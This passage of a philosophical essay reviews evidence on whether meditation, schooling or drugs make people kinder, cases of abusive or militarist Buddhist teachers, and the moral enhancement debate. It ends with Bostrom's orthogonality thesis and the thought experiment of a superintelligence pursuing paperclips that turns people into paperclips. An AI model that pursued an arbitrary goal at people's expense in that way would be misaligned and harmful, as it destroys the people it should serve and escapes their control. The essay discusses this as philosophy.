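- **Altruistically motivated behaviour.** People decided how much money to give a stranger, how much to entrust to one, and how much of €50 to donate to charity. In a computer maze, they could spend their limited supply of keys on opening gates for another player. This factor also included some hypothetical choices about dividing money.
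- **Norm-motivated behaviour.** People could pay to punish a player who had treated them or someone else unfairly. Every ten cents they spent cost that player thirty.
- **Self-reported prosociality.** People filled in questionnaires about how helpful, empathetic and manipulative they were.

Since the factors barely correlated, people who described themselves as generous were hardly more likely than anyone else to give money away.

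### Only compassion training raised giving

The table shows how much more each module changed people's scores than no training did, in standard deviations:

| Module | Altruistically motivated behaviour | Norm-motivated behaviour | Self-reported prosociality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | no significant effect | no effect | 0.27 |
| Compassion | 0.30 | no effect | 0.40 |
| Perspective-taking | no significant effect | no effect | 0.36 |

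Compassion training had a small effect on altruistic behaviour. If the changes in both groups followed bell curves, a randomly chosen trained person would have improved more than a randomly chosen untrained person about 58% of the time. Spending on punishment fell in every group, trained or not, probably because people got used to the games.

People described themselves as more prosocial after every module, and after nine months the gain was 0.64 standard deviations. But changes in these self-descriptions had almost no correlation (−0.02) with changes in how generously people behaved. From questionnaires alone, researchers would have concluded that all three modules worked, and that they worked better the longer people practised.

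The main result is less secure than it looks. To show that training made a difference, the researchers first had to show that altruistic behaviour changed differently in the four groups over time. It did, but with a p-value of 0.042, so chance alone would produce differences at least that large about once in 24 studies. The first group took all three modules and showed no significant rise (p = 0.53), while the second took the same modules in a different order and improved. The compassion module's effect did not differ significantly between groups, so the first group's result may be due to chance, but a large effect would probably have shown up in both the first and second groups.

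Böckler and colleagues also compared each module mainly with no training. The result was significant only for compassion training, but this does not establish that it works better than the other two modules, because similar effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold. Direct comparisons between the modules appear only in the paper's supplement.

Expectation might explain some of the effect. People who have spent three months wishing strangers well can guess what the researchers hope for when asked how much they will give to a stranger, while people who have spent that time attending to their breath get no such hint. The team tried to limit this by making the tests anonymous and keeping the teachers away from the data. Participants were still practising when they were tested, so these results cannot show whether they stayed more generous after they stopped.

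### Understanding other people is not intelligence

The perspective-taking module came closest to training the intellect, and it did not significantly increase generosity. A companion paper, *Differential benefits of mental training types* (Trautwein, Kanske and colleagues, 2020), found that each module mainly improved the skill it was meant to train. Perspective-taking made people somewhat better at working out what others were thinking, while compassion training increased the warmth and concern they felt the most.

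In the review *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, Singer (2025) writes that people with psychopathy or chronic aggression can work out what others think but are less inclined to feel what others feel.

But learning to guess that a colleague is speaking as his inner clown does not raise general intelligence. The module didn't teach people to solve unfamiliar problems or remember more, and they might have scored the same on an IQ test afterwards. The ReSource Project therefore cannot refute the claim that enough extra intelligence would make people kinder. If its main result holds up, it suggests that people can become more generous through a course not meant to make them more intelligent, which counts against the idea that moral growth requires a gain in intelligence.

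### What happens when researchers combine the trials

*The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) reviewed 22 randomised trials with 1,685 healthy adults and combined the results of 16 of them. Meditation had a moderate prosocial effect overall (r = 0.26). Participants became more compassionate and empathetic, but the effects on aggression, prejudice and feelings of connection to others were small enough to be due to chance.

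The compassion result is weaker evidence of changed conduct than it seems, because many of the trials measured it with a questionnaire about self-compassion. The questionnaire covers much the same feelings that people are taught to have in the meditation. Someone who has spent eight weeks practising kindness towards herself will probably say that she is kinder to herself, but her answers don't show how she treats other people, such as whether she visits her father in hospital.

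Meditation's effect on compassion was statistically significant only when one of the study's authors had taught the meditation. An author might teach with more enthusiasm or unintentionally reveal which answers he wants. Kreplin and colleagues rated 61% of the studies as weak and none as strong. In one paper, the researchers treated a p-value of 0.069 as support for meditation and, a page later, dismissed the same value as non-significant when it did not favour meditation.

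The review is best known for finding a statistically significant rise in compassion compared with people on a waiting list, but not compared with people who did another activity, such as watching a nature video. The estimated effects were nearly identical, at 0.36 against waiting lists and 0.37 against other activities, but the second estimate was much less precise, with a margin of error that ran from slightly below zero to 0.78. The figures therefore don't support the abstract's statement that compassion increased only in the waiting-list studies. There were too few good trials with active control groups to know whether the training increases compassion more than other activities do.

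Good control groups are hard to design. If half the volunteers learn to meditate and the rest watch videos about birds, everyone can guess which half is supposed to improve. A researcher named Smith invented a meditation technique and wrote a 71-page manual for it so that his control group would also expect to improve. An assistant who believed in the technique taught it to the group, who sat in a dark room for twenty minutes twice a day and thought about whatever they liked.

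Other reviews are more favourable. *Spreading positive change*, a 2023 review, cites studies in which people behaved more prosocially after meditating once for a few minutes. These effects might just reflect a good mood, which is not moral growth unless it lasts. *Effects of loving-kindness meditation on prosocial behavior* (2024) combined studies of brief loving-kindness meditation and found an effect of 0.303 standard deviations against active control groups, almost the same as in the ReSource Project. In the paper's own three experiments, though, people who practised loving-kindness meditation felt more love than those who focused on their breathing, but did not reliably donate more.

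### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Recent trials have not settled the question. In *Assessing the effect of Loving-Kindness Meditation on pain and social well-being*, Young, O'Connell and colleagues (2026) avoided several of the usual problems by publishing their plan in advance, using recordings by a teacher who was not an author, and giving the control group an equally long course of muscle relaxation. After four weeks of 15-minute sessions, people kept a daily list of small acts such as holding a door open or helping with someone's work. Neither group helped more than before. The relaxation group came to feel better supported by friends and family than the loving-kindness group did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

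That trial had only 69 participants, so it may have missed a small effect. If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations, a simple two-group comparison of 69 people would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The trial also took place during the pandemic, when people had fewer chances for everyday courtesies such as holding a door open.

A much larger trial had a better result. Sun (2026), in *Longitudinal effects of compassion training on emotion regulation and prosocial moral development*, compared eight weeks of compassion training with equally intensive relaxation among 876 adolescents in four Chinese secondary schools. A year later, the compassion group had gained about 0.28 standard deviations more on a measure of prosocial moral development, although some of the earlier benefit had faded. An effect that lasts a year is closer to moral growth than a change in mood is. But to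 the extent that the score relies on students' self-reports, it doesn't show how they behave. Self-reports were a poor guide to generosity in the ReSource Project.

Researchers still run trials without an active control group. In *The effects of short video app–guided loving-kindness meditation* (2025), 50 employees watched a three-minute meditation video every day for four weeks and another 50 did nothing. The viewers improved on all six psychological scales, but this doesn't show whether the meditation itself helped or whether any pleasant three-minute break would have worked as well.

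The trials suggest that compassion training likely makes people slightly more generous, at least while they are practising. The evidence that training attention alone does so is weaker. None of these courses comes close to turning a selfish person into a generous one, but they all lasted nine months or less, while monks practise for decades.

### Feeling better than other people

Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*, tested the prediction that meditation and yoga inflate the ego, although these practices are supposed to quieten it. They reasoned that practising any skill makes it more important to a person's identity, and that people tend to overestimate themselves at whatever they consider important. A keen cook, for example, is more likely than other people to overrate his own cooking.

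According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Yoga and Meditation May Enhance, Not Diminish, Our Sense of Self*, 93 students at eight German yoga schools answered questions after some of their classes, and in other weeks after at least a day without yoga. After class, they rated themselves further above their fellow students at yoga and scored higher on self-esteem and communal narcissism, an inflated view of how much good one does in the world. In a second study, 162 experienced meditators answered similar questions before or after a recorded loving-kindness meditation. Their self-enhancement was also higher after meditating.

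A Canadian team repeated both experiments with 97 yoga students and 300 university students. *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement* (2021) reports that people again thought more highly of themselves after practising. It did not clearly confirm that this happened because yoga or meditation had become more important to their identity.

Gebauer thinks that overestimating oneself slightly is healthy, and a little pride after a yoga class is a minor fault that may fade within hours. The experiments do not show that years of practice make people vain, and a Buddhist would expect some vanity to remain, since conceit is among the last of the ten fetters to break. But they suggest why people in the ReSource Project described themselves as kinder after every module, while the untrained group did not. If meditation improves people's opinion of their own goodness, they will report moral growth whether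 or not it has happened.

### Sogyal Rinpoche

A person who overrates his own goodness can do much more harm if thousands of students agree with him. Sogyal Rinpoche was one of the best-known Tibetan Buddhist teachers in the West. Senior lamas had recognised him in childhood as the reincarnation of a famous master, and his book *The Tibetan Book of Living and Dying* (1992) sold millions of copies. In 2017 eight long-standing students wrote a letter accusing him of beating students, coercing women into sex and living in luxury on donations.

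Sogyal's organisation, Rigpa, asked Karen Baxter of the London law firm Lewis Silkin to investigate. In her 2018 report, she concluded on the balance of probabilities that Sogyal had subjected some students in his inner circle to serious physical, sexual and emotional abuse. She also found that some senior people in Rigpa had known of at least part of it and failed to act. She did not uphold every allegation. Sogyal had told his students that he had never acted out of selfishness or meant anyone harm. He died in 2019, and no court ever convicted him.

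The report is good evidence that a man can teach compassion to great acclaim while treating people cruelly. It is weaker evidence that spiritual growth can occur without moral growth, because we would also need to know that Sogyal had grown spiritually. He wrote movingly about letting go, but al-Ghazālī could describe renunciation perfectly well before he had renounced anything. A teacher who uses his students for sex and money does not seem to have lost much of his attachment or self-concern.

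### Zen teachers and Japan's wars

Japan's wars provide a harder case. Brian Victoria, a Zen priest from the United States, argued in *Zen at War* (1997) that most of Japan's Zen leaders supported its wars of conquest and used Buddhist teaching to justify them. One of them, the celebrated master Harada Daiun, wrote in 1939 that a soldier who simply marches when ordered to march, and shoots when ordered to shoot, displays the highest wisdom. Harada's student Yasutani Haku'un, who later taught several of the first Western Zen teachers, published a book in 1943 that supported the war and contained antisemitic remarks.

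Victoria's critics say he is unfair to some of the people he accuses. Kemmyō Taira Satō, a Buddhist priest and scholar, argued that Victoria quoted D. T. Suzuki, the writer who made Zen famous in the West, out of context, and that Suzuki privately opposed the war with the United States. Muhō Noelke, a former abbot of the temple where Sawaki Kōdō once taught, accused Victoria of distorting Sawaki's remarks about his own time as a soldier. Victoria has defended his readings, and the argument over Suzuki is still unsettled.

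These criticisms matter for the reputations of Suzuki and Sawaki but do little to help Harada or Yasutani, who published their views under their own names. Two large Zen organisations have also apologised for supporting the war, the Sōtō school in 1992 and the Myōshin-ji branch of the Rinzai school in 2001.

Another defence is that nearly every institution in Japan supported the war, Christian churches included, and that people who objected could go to prison. So Zen may not have made anyone more warlike. But awakening is supposed to free people from fear, so fear of the police would be an odd excuse for an awakened man. Some priests did resist the state. Uchiyama Gudō, a Sōtō priest and socialist, denounced the emperor and the army, and the government executed him in 1911.

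Zen practice may well have helped some soldiers overcome fear and self-concern. Sugimoto Gorō, an army officer who practised Zen for years and died fighting in China in 1937, wrote that Zen was important for soldiers because it taught them to get rid of the self and serve the emperor. If he was describing himself accurately, he had lost some of his fear and selfishness, but this did not make him a good man, because it made him more useful in a brutal invasion. Nor had he grown spiritually in every respect, since his devotion to the emperor looks dogmatic.

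### "He was never awakened"

Buddhists often respond to such cases by saying that the teacher was never awakened. This resembles the claim that someone who acts badly never really knew what was right, and it can be just as hard to refute. In the early Buddhist texts, an arahant is incapable of deliberately killing, stealing, lying or having sex. An abusive arahant is therefore impossible by definition, but the definition does not help anyone identify an arahant.

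To test the claim, we need a sign of awakening other than good behaviour. Zen seems to have one, because a master examines his students privately and certifies those whose insight he considers genuine. Harada certified Yasutani in this way. Suppose twenty senior teachers wrote down which of their colleagues they considered awakened and sealed the list. Independent investigators would follow all the colleagues for twenty years without knowing who was listed. If those on the list abused students as often as the rest, then either awakening does not prevent abuse or the senior teachers cannot recognise it.

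A defender could keep his view even after this experiment by saying that the senior teachers had made a mistake. But he would have to admit that the best judges in his tradition can't tell who is awakened, so a student would have no good reason to obey a teacher against her own conscience just because other masters vouched for him.

Some Buddhists do not use this defence. Bernie Glassman, an American Zen teacher from a Jewish family, trained with one of Yasutani's students. When Yasutani's wartime writings became known in the West, Glassman did not deny that Yasutani was enlightened. He suggested that anyone who thinks enlightenment rules out bigotry and militarism should change their definition of enlightenment. On his view, a person can be enlightened and still behave immorally.

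### Insight without ethics

Another reply is that insight is incomplete without ethical training, one of the three trainings Buddhists traditionally combine. Kreplin and colleagues report that many traditional practitioners worry that secular mindfulness courses teach people to pay attention without teaching them what is right. The Dalai Lama, who in 2017 called Sogyal disgraced, has long told students to make a teacher's misconduct public instead of explaining it away as a sign of higher wisdom.

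This reply allows for insight without good conduct. Unlike the claim that a teacher was never awakened, it predicts that people who combine meditation with ethical training will behave better than people who only meditate. The ReSource Project weakly supports this prediction, because training in compassion increased giving and training in attention did not increase it significantly. But wishing people well is different from keeping moral rules, so a better trial would give two groups the same meditation training and teach only one of them to follow the precepts.

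Yasutani is a problem for this reply too. He had been ordained as a boy and had vowed not to kill. In a passage of his 1943 book that Victoria translates, he argues that someone who has taken that vow should kill as many of the enemy as possible in a war, because compassion requires people to help the good and punish the wicked. Yasutani had been trained in ethics, and he used his intelligence to find a reading of the precept that allowed what his government wanted. A defender who says that Yasutani's ethical training must have been incomplete as well needs to explain what complete training would involve, without relying on how people behave afterward.

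## Could human intelligence be raised without improving morality, and which should come first?

Making people more intelligent might make the world more dangerous if clever people can use their intelligence for bad ends, as Yasutani did when he argued his way around the vow not to kill. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made this argument about cognitive enhancement in 2008. Cognitive enhancement means improving memory, attention or reasoning through education, drugs or other technology. They wanted it to be accompanied by moral enhancement, which improves dispositions such as altruism and a sense of justice. Their best-known critic, the philosopher John Harris, thinks the most reliable way to make people morally better is to improve their thinking.

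Education already raises intelligence somewhat. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling adds between one and five IQ points. Drugs are less promising so far. Pavarini, McKeown and Singh note in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* (2018) that researchers still dispute whether "smart drugs" improve thinking or motivation. The philosophers are therefore arguing mostly about technology that doesn't exist yet, though their arguments apply to any large gain in intelligence.

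### The argument that intelligence is dangerous without morality

In outline, Persson and Savulescu's argument runs:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific knowledge spreads the power to cause great harm. A few governments gained the power to destroy the world in the twentieth century, and biological weapons and other technology could give it to millions of people in this one.
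3. In a population of billions, a few people will want to use that power, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Cognitive enhancement speeds up science, so it brings this danger closer.
5. Cognitive enhancement is therefore dangerous until someone finds effective means of moral enhancement and people use them.

Persson and Savulescu defend the first step in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, their 2013 reply to Harris, with the example of a driver who could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd but has probably never had the chance to save as many. Harris objects that smallpox vaccination has saved enormous numbers of people. Persson and Savulescu reply that the final campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, while spreading the disease would take far less time and knowledge. They accept that people in rich countries can save hundreds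 of lives by donating to charity, but say this is possible only because the world is very unequal and other people have already built good charities.

They also claim that killing someone does more harm than saving her does good. A life is like a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes one card but needs nearly all of them to stay up. A rescuer supplies only one of the conditions for her survival, so he can't take credit for all the good years that follow. This conflicts with their own definition of a benefit, under which an action benefits someone if it leaves her better off than she would have been without it. Suppose a man pulls a girl out of a river and she lives another sixty happy years. By that definition he has benefited her by sixty years, the same sixty a murderer would have taken from her. But the first step doesn't need this claim, because chances to kill are much more common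 than chances to rescue.

A made-up example shows how the second and third steps work together. Suppose that one person in ten million would destroy civilisation if they could. If a million people have the means, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 10%. If a hundred million people have the means, the chance is over 99.99%, even though people's morals have not changed.

The same example shows how much moral enhancement would have to achieve. If it halved the share of people with such wishes, the chance of disaster would still be over 99%. Bringing it back down to 10% would require eliminating the wish in 99% of these people, who are probably the least likely to volunteer. An audience member raised this problem at a 2013 debate in Belgrade, published as *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (Harris and Savulescu, 2015). Savulescu replied that moral enhancement would never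 be universal and could only change the odds, perhaps by improving political leaders' decisions or helping children acquire moral skills. That is a sensible aim, but better political leaders would not stop someone working alone in a home laboratory.

Moral enhancement seems better suited to disasters that build up from millions of small selfish decisions, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, than to those that a few malicious people cause. Ahlskog (2017) draws this distinction in *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* and says his own proposals could help only with the first kind. If most people became slightly less selfish, carbon emissions might fall a good deal, even if a few people carried on as before.

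### Would education work better than drugs?

Harris agrees that the dangers are real, but doubts that drugs will help. In the debate, he said the available drugs act on simple attitudes that helped our distant ancestors cooperate with people they knew. Such a drug might make him quicker to help someone who fell down in front of him, but less aware that people he can't see may need help more. For example, a woman who took it might spend £500 on her neighbour's sick dog when she would otherwise have sent the money to a malaria charity.

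There is some evidence for this worry. Ahlskog cites research in which the hormone oxytocin made people more cooperative within their own group and more spiteful towards outsiders, though he is unsure whether these effects are real. He also cites a study in which MDMA (ecstasy) increased empathy towards friends but not strangers. Persson and Savulescu answer that they want to strengthen people's sense of justice as well as their altruism, and would be glad to weaken family ties to the extent that these lead to nepotism. But the drugs Ahlskog discusses seem to have different effects from the ones they want.

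Harris also thinks people need some of the dispositions that moral enhancers might suppress, because a mother may have to be violent to protect her child from an attacker. Savulescu answers that a change that does not lead people to act better is not a moral enhancement. This is true by definition, so it doesn't help anyone decide which drug to take.

Persson and Savulescu's best argument against relying on education is that people often know what is right and don't do it. A man may accept that racist theories are false and still feel uneasy when a foreign family moves in next door. Harris himself says we are "lamentably bad" at doing what we know we should. It is hard to see how better reasoning would help this man if he already knows what he ought to think of his neighbours.

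Persson and Savulescu's historical argument is weaker. They say that people have improved very little morally since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, despite centuries of moral education. But they also quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that if twentieth-century wars had killed people at the rate typical of tribal societies, two billion would have died instead of 100 million. If he is right, the rate of killing fell by 95%. Better government may explain more of this than better character, and Persson and Savulescu point out that a single war could now kill everyone. Still, people have evidently found ways to behave much less violently without changing their biology.

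Harris can also point to Sweden, which made children stay in school longer in the mid-twentieth century. Economists later estimated that each extra year of school made men about 7% less likely to have a criminal conviction. Since schooling raises intelligence, this is roughly what he would expect. But school also keeps boys occupied, teaches them to follow rules and helps them get better jobs, so the gain in intelligence may have had little to do with the drop in convictions.

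### Ritalin

Savulescu and Harris both used Ritalin, a drug for attention deficit disorder, as an example, but of different kinds of enhancement. Savulescu called it partly a moral enhancer because it helps children control their impulses, do what they know is right and stop hitting other children. Harris agreed that it does these things but thought its main value was cognitive, because it helps children concentrate, organise themselves and do better at school.

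The improvements in schoolwork and behaviour seen with Ritalin are largely one effect. A boy who can stop and think before he acts will finish more of his sums and hit his sister less often. Whether this makes him a better person depends on what he wants. Suppose one boy lashes out when he is frustrated and is sorry afterwards, while another waits until the teacher has left the room before he torments a smaller child. Better self-control would help the first boy behave as he already wishes he did, but it might only make the second boy better at waiting until no one is watching. It is also unclear whether Ritalin makes either boy more intelligent, since a boy who can finally sit through a test may score higher without being better at solving problems.

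Pavarini and colleagues think examples like this show that cognitive and moral abilities are too closely connected to enhance separately. They cite experiments in which people who had slept badly were more likely to cheat in a trivia test. In another experiment, people cheated more in an economic game after a tiring attention task with colour words printed in the wrong colour. That experiment was based on the theory that self-control gets used up, which has not held up well. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested whether a demanding task weakens people's self-control on the next one, and together they found almost no effect.

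The sleep experiments may be more reliable, but they concern alertness rather than intelligence. A tired physicist is still more intelligent than most well-rested people. Pavarini and colleagues also describe effects in the opposite direction, including an experiment in which people did worse on an intelligence test after reading that they would probably end up alone in life. These results suggest that conditions such as rest and friendship help people both think and behave well. They don't show that a large gain in intelligence would make anyone kinder, and Pavarini and colleagues accept that some exceptionally gifted people do terrible things.

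### Fenton's dilemma

Rapid moral enhancement by drugs or genetic changes would require significant scientific advances, as Persson and Savulescu admitted in their original paper. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), argues that this leaves them with a dilemma. If scientists speed up their work, malicious people may get better weapons before anyone discovers a moral enhancer, but if scientists slow down, nobody will discover one.

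Fenton also thinks they underestimated what science has to offer. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a small amount, and said it would be "almost crazy" to enter. But the gain is small only for people whose lives are already good. A farmer whose crops keep failing, or a parent whose child has an incurable disease, could gain a great deal. Refusing to enter may not be safe either, because stopping climate change might require more capable scientists.

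Persson and Savulescu replied in 2013 that they had claimed only that scientific progress was bad in one respect, and had not tried to settle whether it was bad overall. They said that because they consider moral enhancement urgent, it would make little sense for them to oppose cognitive enhancement that might help scientists achieve it. They asked why we can't have both, with some of the faster research going towards moral enhancement.

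This gets them out of the dilemma, but only by giving up the claim that moral enhancement must come first. It also makes their position milder than it had sounded. Fenton quotes their claim in the 2008 paper that "it will be bad for us" if scientific knowledge keeps growing even by traditional means. In another paper, they speculated that technological progress became harmful overall about half a century ago, when it first allowed people to end all worthwhile life on Earth, and that it will remain harmful until people can handle such power responsibly.

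Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), propose that new cognitive enhancers first go only to researchers who are trying to develop moral enhancers, after psychologists have screened out anyone dangerous. Once those researchers had found a safe and effective moral enhancer, everyone could choose whether to take it, but only people who had taken it could have the cognitive enhancers.

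Gordon and Ragonese admit that some researchers might have bad intentions and that the drugs might leak out, but they think these risks are smaller than the risk of never developing moral enhancers. A more serious problem is that discoveries spread even when drugs do not, so a terrorist could use brilliant people's published work without being brilliant himself. In the Belgrade debate, Harris described two teams of scientists who had made a strain of bird flu spread through the air. They wanted to understand a mutation that might happen naturally, but their methods could also help someone make a weapon. Savulescu suggested letting only people with security clearance see such results. This would address the danger without changing anyone's intelligence or morality, but it would slow down honest researchers who lacked clearance.

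### Does improving someone's mind include making them wise?

Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, reject an assumption behind the whole dispute, which is that people can aim at cognitive enhancement without aiming at moral enhancement. Their main argument is roughly this:

1. What makes something a cognitive enhancement is that it aims at cognitive flourishing, which means having a mind that is in good condition.
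2. Cognitive flourishing includes wisdom as well as knowledge.
3. Wisdom is a moral good, so a person who becomes wiser also becomes morally better.
4. So anyone who aims at cognitive enhancement is aiming partly at moral improvement.

They support the second step with two imaginary people. One of them, Derek, spends nearly all his time memorising baseball statistics. His relationships suffer, he knows too little about the rest of the world to make everyday decisions, and he finds conversations increasingly confusing. He knows more facts than most people but lacks practical wisdom, which Carter and Gordon treat as knowing how to live well.

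Matilda knows a lot about science and mathematics and wants people to accept her. She asks Susan, a popular newspaper columnist, how to live, and Susan gives her a long list of good advice. Matilda believes all of it without asking why any of it is true or how it fits together. Carter and Gordon say she has practical wisdom, because she knows how to live well, but not theoretical wisdom, which requires a deep understanding of important subjects.

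Matilda probably doesn't have practical wisdom either. If Susan's list includes both loyalty and honesty, Matilda won't know what to do when a friend asks her to lie for him. Aristotle would probably have compared her to a beginner who can recite the phrases of a science he has not yet learned.

The two cases show that knowing many facts is not enough for a mind to be in good condition. But they don't show that intelligence brings wisdom, and if anything they suggest that it doesn't. Derek must have a good memory, and a drug that improved it might just help him memorise more about baseball. Matilda is clever enough to question Susan's advice, but she doesn't.

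Neither of them is wicked, so the cases don't connect wisdom with morality. To make that connection, Carter and Gordon argue that a person can't live well without knowing how. They also cite the philosopher Dennis Whitcomb's remark that everyone who writes about wisdom seems to assume a wise person can't be wicked, though Whitcomb disagrees. But they accept that a person can know how to live well and still not do so. If wisdom is only a kind of knowledge, a wise person could be cruel. But if wisdom rules out cruelty, becoming wise takes good motives as well as a good mind, and a drug that improved reasoning might not supply those motives.

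The argument therefore applies only to a richer idea of cognition than what intelligence tests measure. Someone who wants to design a deadly virus needs memory, concentration and problem-solving skill. If a drug improved all three but left him no wiser, Carter and Gordon could say that it had not fully achieved the aim of cognitive enhancement, but the virus would be just as deadly. They concede in a footnote that neither cognitive nor moral enhancement is sufficient for the other.

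They also argue that moral enhancement must involve cognitive enhancement, because moral emotions involve judgements. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds that anger at someone is the judgement that they have wronged you. If she is right, nobody could become more compassionate without judging some things differently. But someone who starts to think that a stranger's pain matters does not become better at solving problems by doing so.

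### How closely are wisdom and intelligence related?

More intelligent people might tend to be wiser, even if wisdom isn't part of intelligence. The psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues have measured what they call wise reasoning by giving people accounts of conflicts, such as a dispute between immigrants and locals, and asking how events will unfold. People score higher if they consider several points of view, recognise the limits of what they know, expect that things may change and look for a compromise.

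Scores on tests of wise reasoning usually correlate only weakly or moderately with intelligence. Even if the correlation were 0.3, intelligence would account for only 9% of the variance in those scores. In a 2010 study of Americans, older people reasoned more wisely about conflicts than younger people did, although they did worse on tests of solving unfamiliar problems. A later study found that people who reasoned more wisely tended to have better relationships and be more satisfied with their lives, but that more intelligent people did not tend to have greater well-being.

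People also reason more wisely about some problems than others. In 2014 Grossmann and Ethan Kross asked students to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's had been unfaithful. The students reasoned more wisely about the friend's relationship than about their own, but the difference disappeared when they thought about their own problem as an outsider would. They could evidently reason more wisely about their own lives without becoming more intelligent.

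These results count against the idea that raising intelligence would automatically make people much wiser. But the tests don't measure everything Carter and Gordon mean by wisdom. A skilled blackmailer could score very well, because he has to see the situation as his victim does, admit what he doesn't know and propose a compromise the victim will accept.

### Intelligence as a multiplier

Ahlskog models how intelligence could improve conduct without changing anyone's motives. In his model, each person divides a limited amount of effort among themselves, their family and friends, and everyone else, depending on how much they care about each. Cognitive enhancement would give them more mental effort to divide, so everyone they already care about, including strangers, would get more.

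Suppose a woman has 10 units of effort and divides them in proportion to how much she cares. She gives herself a weight of 6, her family and friends 3, and strangers 1. The numbers and the rule of strict proportion are only illustrations:

| Change | Effort for herself | Effort for family and friends | Effort for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Her total effort doubles | 12 | 6 | 2 |
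| Her care for family and friends doubles | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Her self-interest halves | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

Suppose a woman spends 60% of her effort on herself and the rest on two groups, strangers and her family and friends. If she doubles her care for family and friends, less is left for strangers. Harris worries that drugs that increase sympathy would have this effect. Ahlskog therefore recommends reducing self-interest, which leaves more for both groups, and combining this with cognitive enhancement. If her total effort doubles with the same shares, strangers get twice as much, but she is no less selfish because she still keeps 60% for herself.

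The evidence for this model is thin. Ahlskog says that studies of intelligence and helping have had mixed results, and that none has tested the mechanism he proposes. In one study he mentions, more intelligent people gave better help, but not more of it. For example, if a man collapses in the street, a clever passer-by might think to look for a medical bracelet while everyone else gives him water.

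Ahlskog leaves out people who want to hurt others, but they are easy to add. Suppose a person's effect on others is their ability multiplied by their motive, and a drug doubles everyone's ability from 10 to 20. A nurse with a motive of +3 goes from doing 30 units of good to 60. A man who cares about nobody has a motive of 0, so he still does nothing for anyone. A blackmailer with a motive of −3 goes from doing 30 units of harm to 60. In this example, the drug increases the good the nurse does and the harm the blackmailer does without improving the character of either.

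Whether raising intelligence alone helps a whole society depends on how much easier it is to do harm than good. In a hypothetical town where 999 people have a motive of +1, one has a motive of −1, and everyone's ability is 10, the 999 people do 9,990 units of good. If harm is 500 times as easy as good, the remaining person does 5,000 units of harm, leaving the town with a net gain of 4,990. If harm is 1,000 times as easy, that person does 10,000 units, leaving a net loss of 10. Doubling everyone's ability would double the gain in the first case and the loss in the second.

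Fenton disagrees with Persson and Savulescu largely about which of these towns is more like the real world. The example leaves out that clever people can also make harm more difficult, for instance by inventing better vaccines, which supports Fenton. It also leaves out that humanity can't recover from extinction, while a town can recover from a loss of 10 units. Persson and Savulescu argued that this permanence could be a reason not to pursue cognitive enhancement even if its expected benefits exceeded its expected harms.

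### Do moral enhancers work?

Savulescu says some moral enhancers already exist. One of his examples is propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure, which reduced unconscious racial bias in an experiment by his student Sylvia Terbeck. The experiment had only 36 volunteers, who each took a single dose of propranolol or a placebo. The test measured how quickly they associated faces of different races with good and bad words, which is a poor guide to how someone treats other people. The drug didn't change the prejudice they openly expressed.

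Another of his examples is hormonal treatment for men who are sexually attracted to children. It reduces their sex drive, and Persson and Savulescu say that no cognitive enhancement is as effective at preventing them from offending. If they are right, that is a good reason to offer the treatment. But a man who takes it does not necessarily care more about children, and he may be as dangerous as before if he stops.

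Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, might produce something closer to moral growth, because people report effects long after the drug has left their bodies. Ahlskog cites experiments in which volunteers described themselves as more altruistic and less judgemental fourteen months later. Volunteers reported more positive changes after psilocybin than after methylphenidate, the active ingredient of Ritalin. But the experiments were small, the volunteers already had some interest in religion or spirituality, and most people can tell whether they have taken a hallucinogen. Self-reports are also weak evidence of kindness, as the ReSource Project showed.

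In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to calling any of these drugs moral enhancers. He accepts that some drugs may change people's behaviour and emotions in ways we like. But if that were enough, alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana could also make people more moral. A man who becomes affectionate when he drinks has not become a better person, especially if the affection is gone once he is sober.

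Savulescu has imagined a much more powerful moral enhancer called the God machine, a computer that reads everyone's mind and, if someone decides to commit murder, changes his intention without his noticing. Harris thinks it would destroy people's freedom, including the freedom to do wrong, and would prevent them from learning from their mistakes. Savulescu replies that the freedom to murder isn't worth protecting. He may be right that a society should use such a machine if it worked perfectly, but someone who kept needing it would not have grown morally.

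Nobody has yet shown that a drug makes healthy people lastingly kinder, so waiting for one before trying to raise intelligence could take a very long time. Waiting would also do nothing about the dangerous knowledge people already have. Carter and Gordon recommend a more practical approach. They would ask what each enhancement improves, whether it would lead people to treat each other better or worse, and whether it would make destructive technology more likely, instead of asking whether it is cognitive or moral. An extra year of school for poor children would probably do well on all three questions. A drug that helped virologists work twice as fast might save millions of lives, but it would need much more caution, even if most virologists are kind.

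## Would a far more intelligent machine be morally better?

A drug that helped virologists think faster would leave them with whatever sympathy for others they already had. A machine might have no sympathy to begin with, so some philosophers worry that a superintelligence, a machine much more intelligent than any human, would be indifferent to people. Others defend the sufficiency claim for superintelligence. They think a mind far better than ours at finding the truth would also find out what is right and act on it.

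### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. This is called the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and final goals can be drawn as perpendicular axes of a graph, on which almost every point represents a possible mind. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were intelligent enough, it might turn everything, including people, into paperclips without malice.

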